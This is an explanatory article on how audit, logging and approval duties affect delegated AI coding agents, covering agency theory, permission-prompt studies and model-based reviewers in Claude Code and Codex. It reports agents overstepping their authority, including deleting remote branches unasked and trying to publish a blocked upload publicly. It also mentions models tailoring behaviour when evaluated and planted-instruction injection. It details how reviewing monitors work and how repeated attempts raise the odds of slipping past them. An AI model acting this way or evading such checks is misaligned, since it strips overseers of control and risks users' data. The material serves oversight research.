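# How audit and approval requirements affect the autonomy of delegated AI agents

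## Discretion, and the duties to log, report and ask

A delegated AI agent is a software system that carries out a task for someone by taking actions as well as giving answers. A large language model usually chooses the steps, and the software around it runs commands, edits files, pays for goods or renews prescriptions. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Principals, vendors and lawmakers require such agents to keep records, report, undergo later checks or wait for permission. Each of these duties imposes some burden, and they differ in how much they leave the agent to decide for itself. Economists worked out much of the relevant theory for managers and employees, decades before people delegated tasks to language models.

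### One task under four regimes

Programmers who share a code repository work on branches, separate lines of development that they later merge into the main one. Local branches are stored only on one programmer's machine, while remote branches are on the server that the whole team uses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about the company's own coding agent, describes an example from its internal incident log in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, selected some by matching a pattern, and issued a delete command. Anthropic now aims to block such a command because the request was vague, the deletion is destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. The default block rules that Willison, a software developer, quotes on his weblog explicitly list deleting remote branches.

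Nobody had told the agent what counts as old, which copies to delete, or whether to show a list first, so it decided all of this itself. The table below shows the same agent receiving the same request under four regimes, and it keeps a log in all four.

| Regime | What the agent decides alone | When a person first comes in | What that person can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging only | Which branches are old, local or remote, and whether to delete them | If and when someone opens the log | Whatever is still repairable by then |
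| Logging with reports | The same | When the report arrives, minutes or weeks after the deletion | The damage, if the report comes in time; the next instruction |
| After-the-fact audit | The same, for this task | At the check, which may cover every deletion or a sample | The damage, if repairable; the agent's future permissions; who answers for the loss |
| Prior approval | Which branches to propose, and how to describe them | Before the command runs | Whether the deletion happens at all |

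Logging means recording what the agent did, with what inputs and under whose authority. Reporting means sending information about the agent's actions or failures to someone entitled to it, such as the repository's owner or a regulator. After-the-fact auditing means checking actions the agent has already taken. Prior approval means that an action may run only after a reviewer has agreed to it. Only prior approval can prevent this deletion, while the other three help people correct the harm, learn from it or assign blame.

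How much they can correct depends on what the log records. In Git, the usual software for such repositories, a branch is a name that points to the latest saved version of some work. If the log holds that version's identifier, and the server has not yet purged the work, an engineer can restore the branch. If the log holds only the number of branches deleted, the engineer has little to go on, and the deletion is close to "irreversible", as Anthropic calls it. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) calls for records of each action that are full enough for an independent reviewer to reconstruct the source, the decision, the approval and the use of the tool. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call such a chain "decision–action lineage" and separate recommendation, decision and execution within it. This separation is useful in the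 branch case, where the agent may have been right about which branches were stale but wrong about its permission to delete them. Reporting adds nothing to the record, but it gets someone to read it sooner, perhaps before the server purges the work.

Employees who expect an audit also take more care, but it is doubtful how far this carries over to software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. An AI agent has no salary to lose, so an audit has to work mainly through the people who configure it, when they narrow its permissions or rewrite its instructions. Expecting an audit may even change an agent's conduct unhelpfully. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites experiments in which language models detected that they were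 being evaluated and tailored their behaviour to the evaluation.

Organizations separated acting from checking long before software existed. Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits survive partly because they separate initiating and implementing decisions from ratifying and monitoring them. In the branch case, the agent initiates and implements decisions. Prior approval is ratification, and audit is a form of monitoring.

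### Discretion and autonomy

Discretion is the set of choices that an agent may make without asking anyone. Autonomy is how much the agent does in practice without a human stepping in, which can be less than its discretion allows. For example, an agent with permission to delete any branch may still stop to ask, or an engineer who is watching may interrupt it. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat autonomy and monitoring as separate dimensions of a delegated task, and monitoring may be continuous, periodic or triggered by particular events. An agent's discretion can therefore be wide or narrow regardless of how closely it is monitored.

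An agent's discretion depends more on how it is deployed than on the underlying model. *AuthorityLens* (2026) analyses Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, under its three settings: ask, auto and full access. The agent's role has the same name in all three, but its authority varies with the operations it can perform, the resources it can reach and the conditions for approval. Vendors can also change an agent's discretion for many users at once. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, since 14 August 2026 new sessions on the company's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in a mode where a separate AI model approves or refuses the agent's actions in the user's place. The branch request could therefore fall under different approval rules in July and September, even with no change in the agent's abilities.

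Being right does not widen an agent's discretion either. *Agentic Artifact Creation* notes that a model may be certain about a decision it has no right to make. Anthropic applies the same principle when it instructs its reviewing model to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A principal who wants fewer interruptions has to grant permission, either case by case or in advance through a mandate, which covers a class of actions within stated limits.

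### Agency costs

Anyone who delegates a decision risks the other party choosing differently than they would have, which economists call the principal-agent problem. In *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), an agency relationship exists when one party contracts with another to do something on its behalf and lets the other make some of the decisions. The paper divides the cost of this relationship into three parts, all of which have counterparts in the repository.

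Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to control the agent's behavior. Jensen and Meckling define monitoring broadly, counting budget restrictions and operating rules as well as observation. Under their definition, both a standing rule against touching remote branches and an hour spent reading the log are monitoring.

Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee that it will not harm the principal, or that it will compensate the principal if it does. Software has no money, so the vendor has to pay these costs. In August 2026, Anthropic decided to stop charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the extra computation that the reviewing model needs. This is plausibly a bonding cost, because the vendor is paying for a safeguard that makes its agent easier to trust.

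The residual loss is the value still lost after both parties have spent sensibly on prevention. It includes useful branches that are deleted anyway and dead ones that an overcautious agent leaves in place. Agency costs are the sum of the three. Since checking costs money, a principal who wants the smallest sum will normally tolerate some residual loss, and one who insists on none may pay more for checking than the lost branches were worth. Reducing the loss adds to the audit burden, which is the total cost of logging, reporting, approval and audit, including the delay and wrongly blocked work they cause.

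The theory assumes that both parties pursue their own interests, which fits AI agents only loosely. The agent that deleted the branches gained nothing by it. Anthropic attributes incidents like this to an overeager model taking initiative in ways the user did not intend. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but warn that a badly specified objective can also make an agent diverge from its principal's interests. The motive makes little difference to the principal, who loses the branches either way. The theory's point about unequal information still applies fully. Kolt notes that users know little about an agent's abilities before they deploy it, that principals in general struggle to verify an agent's work afterwards, and that agency costs typically rise with the complexity of the task and the discretion that goes with it.

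### Formal and real authority

Prior approval does not necessarily give the reviewer control, even though it looks like the strictest of the four duties because nothing runs without her consent. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A principal with formal authority can always overrule her subordinate. But if she knows much less than he does, and their aims do not clash too badly, she will do better to accept his proposal than to pick an alternative blindly. She then rubber-stamps his proposals, which gives him real authority without any formal right to it.

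Their model makes this exact. Let B be the value to the principal of the option she would choose if she knew everything. She learns enough to choose it with probability E, at a cost g(E) that climbs ever more steeply as E rises. The agent finds a project to propose with probability e, and his favourite is worth on average a fraction α of B to her. Her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

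The first term covers the cases in which she is informed and decides for herself, and the second covers those in which she is uninformed and signs what the agent proposes. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer properly examines one proposal in ten (E = 0.1), the agent always has a proposal (e = 1), and its proposals are worth 95% of the ideal (α = 0.95). The agent then effectively decides nine cases in ten, and the reviewer still obtains 95.5% of B before accounting for her effort. Examining every proposal would add at most another 4.5%. In the model, the marginal benefit of examining more is (1 − αe)·B, which shrinks as the agent improves. Some rubber-stamping is therefore a reasonable response to a good agent, although approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as similar requests accumulate, can lead her to rubber-stamp far more than is reasonable.

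The result assumes that the agent's proposal never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing, which is a shaky assumption for agents with access to shared systems. Aghion and Tirole address the exception in a footnote. If one of the options would cause a loss, an uninformed principal can withhold her signature until the agent supplies verifiable information that rules it out. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know which branches are stale can still demand proof that none of the branches on the list contains unmerged work. She has to know which loss to rule out, but she doesn't have to understand the whole proposal.

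The same model includes audit as "contingent delegation". The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal may then evaluate the result and reverse it at a cost. She will reverse it only when the loss exceeds that cost. If restoring a deleted branch takes an engineer an hour, branches worth less than an hour's work stay deleted, even when the agent was wrong to delete them. According to Aghion and Tirole, the principal gives up more control under this arrangement than under prior approval, but less than under full delegation. When an action can't be reversed, contingent delegation amounts to full delegation for that action.

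Several conditions, including overload and urgency, give a subordinate more real authority without changing the formal rules. An overloaded superior has too many subordinates to study each proposal, and an urgent decision leaves time only for a cursory look. Both conditions are common in work with AI agents. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article, describes how command-by-command review becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. One of Aghion and Tirole's arguments for leaving subordinates alone is that an employee who fears being overruled will put less effort into finding good projects. This argument looks weaker for AI agents, because a language model has no obvious reason to reduce its effort in the same way. The main drawbacks of supervising an agent closely are therefore that it takes up the reviewer's time and slows the work.

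When a reviewer loses control, it may pass to someone other than the agent. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to AI systems that advise managers, and argues that a system which supplies the menu of options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Park adds that the limits of that menu come partly from the vendor's training, which the organisation using the system cannot revise. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that authority shifts to whoever designs and configures the agent, because the agent has no interest of its own in accumulating power. On either account, the engineer who approves a list of branches may be deferring to the people who decided how the agent searches and what it leaves off the list.

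For approval to carry real authority, *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) requires that the approver be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation in practice. Without these powers, approval may become a formality, and the approver may be blamed for outcomes she could not control. Adding explanations or confidence scores may not fix this, because they have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and machines.

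### Two opposed effects

A duty to log, report or ask can reduce an agent's discretion. Requiring prior approval reduces it directly, because someone else makes the choice and the agent must stop work until they answer. Logging and reporting duties reduce it when a report or an audit leads the principal to withdraw a permission. In the extreme case, the agent loses the task altogether. Tomašev and colleagues observe that the overhead of rigorous monitoring may make a human the cheaper delegate for high-consequence work.

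The same duty can also enlarge what an agent may do, because a principal who can check the agent's work will delegate more. Jensen and Meckling offered their theory partly to explain why managers voluntarily hire independent auditors, and why firms themselves propose restrictions on their own activities to their lenders. Firms accept these restrictions in order to borrow. A similar bargain appears in the documentation of AutoGPT, an early open-source AI agent, which Kolt cites. AutoGPT's developers required the user's consent for its actions and planned to limit the requirement to selected actions as the project progressed. Tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs, need the least trust, and Tomašev and colleagues expect principals to delegate them most freely.

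Both effects can follow from a single rule. Suppose a team lets an unsupervised agent work only on local branches, then allows it to propose remote deletions subject to approval. The agent now stops more often and works on more of the repository. It has less discretion than an agent that deletes remote branches freely, but more than the local-only agent the team was willing to run unsupervised. If the reviewer approves every request without checking it, though, the team has expanded the agent's access without effective review.

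When a duty shrinks an agent's discretion, software can count the resulting stops, hours of waiting and abandoned tasks. A duty can also enlarge that discretion by leading principals to grant permissions they would otherwise have refused, but a log doesn't show which permissions those are.

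## Permission prompts in Claude Code: what human approval catches and costs

Claude Code originally required approval by default before every file write and shell command. It showed the user the proposed action and waited for an answer. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic calls this setting "purposefully conservative" and acknowledges that users couldn't start a large task and walk away. The default is now auto mode, in which a separate model reviews actions, and this has applied on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The manual prompts are still worth studying because Anthropic counted how people answered them and later tested how well they answered.

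### How users answered

In its first report on auto mode, Anthropic said users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, it was reporting 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase, and the two figures may cover different users or kinds of prompt, so the increase is weak evidence that people became more careless.

A high approval rate doesn't show that reviewers are careless. Anthropic concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and if 97% of commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. The important measure is the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that reviewers stop, and nobody can calculate it from approvals without knowing how many of the commands were harmful.

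Users' settings are more informative. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands in Bash, the usual command shell, to run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which is about as permissive because a Python script can also delete files or send data. It is not entirely clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. At some point, 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Although the agent nominally had to ask about everything, many users had given it wider discretion, often far more than the task required.

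Claude Code users can avoid the prompts more safely by using its sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent may act freely. But Anthropic admits that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation, whereas switching off the checks takes one flag. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, prompts showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Because the study examined only reports of harm, we can't use it to estimate how often automatic approval goes wrong.

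Developers describe their own habits in similar terms. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. But about three quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never grant administrator rights.

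*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, gives some reason to doubt that people skim the routine requests but read the dangerous ones. If they did, a 97% approval rate would not be worrying. The survey asked about seven types of agent action, and 64% of respondents said they often approve at least one of them without close review. For reading secrets and other sensitive files, 21% said so. Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes were about as likely as the others to approve at least one type of action this way (61% against 67%, a gap that could easily be chance). Those who knew of security incidents involving agents were more likely to do so than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the association held after adjusting for how much and how long they had used agents. The sample is not representative, and the researchers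 kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out bots, duplicates and rushed answers. Still, the survey suggests that telling developers about the risks will not be enough to make them read the prompts.

### One dangerous prompt per session

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Auto mode's reviewing model judged the same commands.

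The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the model blocked 937, or 89%. The model blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the model allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. Requiring approval from both a tester and the model would therefore have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the model stopped alone. Testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the model missed, so they were a poor backstop for it.

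The result also affects how to interpret the 3% of prompts that users reject in ordinary work. Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and that users catch 13.6% of those. Out of 100,000 prompts, they would reject about 3,000, of which only about 14 would be dangerous commands and the rest harmless or merely unwanted actions. Under these assumptions, the prompts mostly help users steer the agent and provide very little protection against dangerous commands.

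The 13.6% figure has a sampling error of only about two percentage points either way, but there are other reasons to treat it with caution. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and published the result in the article announcing that product as the new default. Willison recounts that, at a conference the month before, Anthropic staff had already told him that almost everyone at the company used auto mode and that its risks were far lower than with an average human reviewer. The article describes the test commands only as clearly dangerous. If they closely resemble the commands that the reviewing model is instructed to block, the 89% figure may overstate how well it does on less familiar ones. The experiment also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, which matters because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by refusing everything.

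The larger problem is that the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it disappeared. Some may have reasoned, correctly, that a command in a test environment could do no real damage. Knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful, but probably not enough to offset this. A developer would presumably do better than 13.6% if a command would wipe her own project, though nobody has measured how much better.

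Two independent experiments found much higher catch rates under different conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach, and most of what they let through was mild. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested phone call to the airport. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68%.

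In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) varied what the reviewer could see. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them malicious, using one of four interfaces. The first, a conventional prompt, gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments of the command, and the third added the user's original restrictions and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth presented the same facts as the log, but as a statement of what the action would bring about.

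| Reviewers | Harmful requests | What the prompt showed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | The command | 13.6% |
| 34 people from outside software | 7 of 18 | A plain-language description | 59.6% |
| 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | A short description | 45.0% |
| 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | The exact arguments as well | 56.7% |
| 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | Arguments, the user's restrictions and a full log | 67.5% |
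| 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | The same facts, assembled into a consequence | 75.8% |

The studies differ in too many ways for the rows to form a single scale, but they show that people can catch harmful requests. Reviewers who met a harmful request every two or three prompts caught far more than those who met one in an entire session. Real work is much closer to the second condition, so the higher figures probably overstate how well reviewers would do there. The volunteers' results also show that better information helps even when harmful requests are equally frequent, although with only 20 people per interface, the final improvement, from the log to the assembled consequence, could be due to chance.

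Reviewers took longer to decide when they had more information. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt and 38.6 seconds with the full log. Reviewers with the full log also reported a noticeably heavier workload and approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests (87.5% against 91.7%). The time required helps explain why people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic says developers using its prompts have to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. A hundred decisions would take about 27 minutes with the conventional prompt and more than an hour with the full log, not counting the time the agent sits idle or the time the developer needs to return to her own work.

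### Approval fatigue

In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewing model's block rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue among users of a coding agent, and it fits what developers say. A third of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee recalled worrying about permissions at first but no longer caring after enough similar requests.

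The catch rate drops steeply, but even testers who were still fresh missed 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can account for only a small part of the failure. Cutting the number of prompts might bring the catch rate back to 17%, which would still be inadequate. The drop may also partly reflect differences between the testers in the early and late groups. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, and testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. If the late group contained more of these testers, the catch rate would fall even if no individual tester became less attentive.

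A field study avoids this problem by following the same people over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly judged pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from coding agents. These reviewers checked finished code rather than individual commands. They approved 27.9% of the agents' work in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

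The agents may have improved, which would make it sensible for reviewers to approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out, because they had no direct measure of code quality and the agents received updates during the period. But they found that the typical pull request had not become smaller, that experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, and that approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the same months. They favour habituation, but the evidence is suggestive at best. Improved quality can't explain approvals in Anthropic's test of command prompts, because the command was obviously dangerous.

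Salerno and colleagues warn that software that learns from its users should not infer from repeated approvals that a user wants a command to run without asking. A developer who has approved the same kind of command forty times may have done so because she was tired or facing a deadline. "Don't ask again" buttons have a similar weakness, because users are most tempted to press one when they are least inclined to think about what it permits.

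### Harm and output in real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in actual work. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 corresponds to damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least this severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode's share was lower at every severity level Anthropic tested.

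These are shares of flagged sessions, so readers can infer little from them about sessions in general unless the pipeline flags sessions in both modes equally readily. Suppose each mode had the same total number of sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If the pipeline had flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of flagged sessions in each mode, so readers can't check whether this happened.

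Users also chose their own mode, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Anthropic recommends reviewing the agent's actions personally for high-stakes changes to production systems, so manual sessions may have contained more of the work that can cause serious damage. But people also leave auto mode running on long tasks, which offer more opportunities for an accident. "Manual approval" here describes what users actually did, which for many of them included the broad allow-rules described above. Auto mode may well be safer than permission prompts as people ordinarily use them, but the comparison doesn't show that it is safer than careful review. Anthropic concedes in its first report that a user who manually approves every action with care would arguably lose protection by switching.

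Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers produce about 25% more pull requests. Fewer interruptions could plausibly explain this, since an agent that doesn't stop to ask can finish more work while its user is away. But these users chose auto mode, and early adopters may already have been more productive or had more work that suits an agent. Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared the same people before and after they switched. Pull requests are also a crude measure of output, because an agent can split the same work into more of them, and someone still has to review each one. The 25% is better treated as an upper guess at the output lost to permission prompts than as an estimate of it.

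### Approving a plan instead of a command

Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. In plan mode, the agent can explore the code but, with few exceptions, can't edit it until the user approves its plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*.

This is probably true, though the two percentages don't measure the same thing. Users often reject a plan to ask for a better one, but they usually reject a command because something is wrong with it. People who turn on plan mode have also already decided to review the approach. No one has yet tested how many users notice a dangerous step inserted into a plan, so the 39% suggests that users engage with plans but doesn't establish how often they would catch such a step.

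A better argument for approving whole plans is that some harms are not visible in any single command. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool and recipient are both approved and the file name looks harmless, but the user has forbidden sending those rows. A reviewer can catch this only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A plan shows the intended steps together, which helps a reviewer catch the agent's good-faith mistakes. It would not have helped here, because the copying was never part of the plan.

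Plans also suit the reasons developers step in. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of respondents said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task, 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The first three problems are easier to judge from a description of the whole task than from a line of shell code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, counts plans and previews of file changes among the most informative things a reviewer can see, but finds that production systems mostly show a raw one-line command.

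Refusals also work better at this level. When a user denies a command, the agent normally looks for another way to reach the same goal. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and kept working. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had tried to set. Codex may have found an acceptable alternative, but a prompt about a single command gave him no way to say whether he objected to that command or to the whole approach.

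Deciding earlier doesn't guarantee a better decision. Yan asked 35 participants to write standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still made most decisions through prompts, and they approved two thirds of the overreach those prompts showed them. Overall, they blocked about 40% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% for participants who reviewed each action. Yan assigned some of this group after the initial randomisation had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomised. The results still suggest that people are reluctant to commit in advance to rules about whole categories of action, whereas a plan at least concerns a task they have just set.

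A sensible arrangement would combine the two levels, with the user approving the plan and the agent carrying out routine steps without asking. A prompt would appear only when the agent departs from the plan or is about to do something irreversible. Developers seem to want roughly this. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65% would like a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% would like one when instructions are ambiguous. In the branch example, a plan that listed the remote branches for deletion would have exposed the misunderstanding before any command ran.

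### From approving to interrupting

As Claude Code users gain experience, they more often let the agent run without approval prompts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026), which predates auto mode, drew on millions of interactions with Anthropic's products. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

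Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching for problems. Part of the rise in interruptions follows almost automatically from approving fewer steps, since users who see a prompt before every action can refuse there and have little need to interrupt. Users who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting or more skilled from the start than the average new user. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which would require more human input.

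Users appear to interrupt the agent mainly to keep its work on course. The most common reasons were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the requirements. None of the leading reasons was to stop something dangerous, but a model sorted the interruptions into these groups, which could have hidden rare but important cases.

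Interrupting also works only if the user notices in time, a limit that prior approval doesn't have. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and a deletion can take less than one. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a terminal for that long. A late interruption may be good enough for work under version control, where someone can undo a bad edit, but not for a deleted database.

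The agent provides some of the oversight by stopping on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), so the user is again deciding on the plan. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. These pauses reduce the agent's autonomy even though no rule requires them. They also depend on the model recognising its own uncertainty, so they give no protection when it is confidently wrong.

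It is unclear whether experienced users replace approval with monitoring. Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers who grant more autonomy compensate with closer review or more safeguards, and found none. In 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action they tested, developers who granted more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build agents, people were involved in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving every step is less practical on long tasks, but this means people are less involved when the work is harder to check.

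Anthropic concludes from its study that rules requiring a human to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should ask instead whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. The company sells the agent and gains when it stops less often, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The evidence on command-by-command approval still supports its objection fairly well, at least for prompts that show a bare command to a busy developer. There is less evidence for the proposed alternative. Monitoring requires a usable record of what the agent did, and only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents reported logging or auditing agent actions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% said they wanted persistent logs.

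## Reviewing models in place of human approvers

Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded to users not reading approval prompts by having a model handle routine approvals. Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code as a research preview on 24 March 2026, and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. Both are still forms of prior approval, but they differ in which actions they review and what the reviewing model can read.

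### How auto mode decides

Claude Code puts each proposed action through a fixed sequence of checks, and the first one that applies settles the matter. Anthropic's *permission modes*, the current documentation, gives the order, which has a few exceptions:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let any code run, such as permission for every Python command, because they would keep the riskiest actions away from the reviewing model.
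2. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, run without review unless they touch certain protected files. Anthropic reasons that users can inspect such edits through version control.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewing model, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The review has two stages. The first is a quick filter that gives a single yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the model considers the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. Anthropic reserves this reasoning for flagged actions because it takes more time and computation.

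The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and other operations the agent asks the software to carry out. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a plausible excuse could lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the tools' output, because a file or web page could contain planted instructions. A separate probe scans that output and warns the agent about suspicious content.

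Anthropic also tried other combinations. Adding the explanations and tool outputs made the reviewing model worse at catching overeager actions. With only the tool calls, the model missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Under the chosen design, however, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewing model can't determine whether the agent found the job in a search or made it up.

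Consent has to be specific. According to Anthropic, a user who writes "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared copy's history) hasn't authorized any force-push until she also names the branch. A prohibition such as "don't push" takes effect more easily and lasts until she lifts it. But the software doesn't store it as a rule and can lose it when condensing a long conversation. Users who need a guarantee have to write a rule that forbids the command.

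### How Auto-review decides

Codex first restricts the agent with a sandbox. By default, the agent can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands without network access, and nobody reviews what it does within those limits. It must request approval to reach the network or write elsewhere. With Auto-review on, the request goes to a separate Codex agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits don't change.

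The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. According to OpenAI's (2026) account of how it runs Codex internally, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough.

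OpenAI gives its reviewer some of the material that Anthropic removes, which adds context for judging a request but also adds text that could mislead the reviewer. The shorter transcript did better in Anthropic's test, but that test used Anthropic's own model and cases, so the result may not apply to Codex.

The two products also leave different actions unreviewed. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) describes Claude Code as intercepting individual actions, and Codex as limiting what the agent can reach and asking for approval to go beyond those limits. If a shell command would delete source files in the project folder, Claude Code's auto mode would normally send it to the reviewing model, but Codex could run it without review because it stays inside the sandbox. Deleting remote branches requires network access, so under default settings it would go to the reviewer in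 both products.

### After a refusal

When they refuse an action, both products give the agent a reason. Anthropic's tells the agent to look for a safer path without trying to get around the block, while OpenAI's tells it to find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

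When a refusal blocks one attempt but lets the session continue, a wrong refusal does fairly little harm, but an agent pursuing something harmful gets several chances. If the reviewing model misses 17% of dangerous actions and judges each attempt independently, an agent that makes three attempts would get at least one past it 43% of the time. Real judgments are not independent, because a model that detects a danger once will often detect it again, but the risk from repeated attempts is still a reason to limit them.

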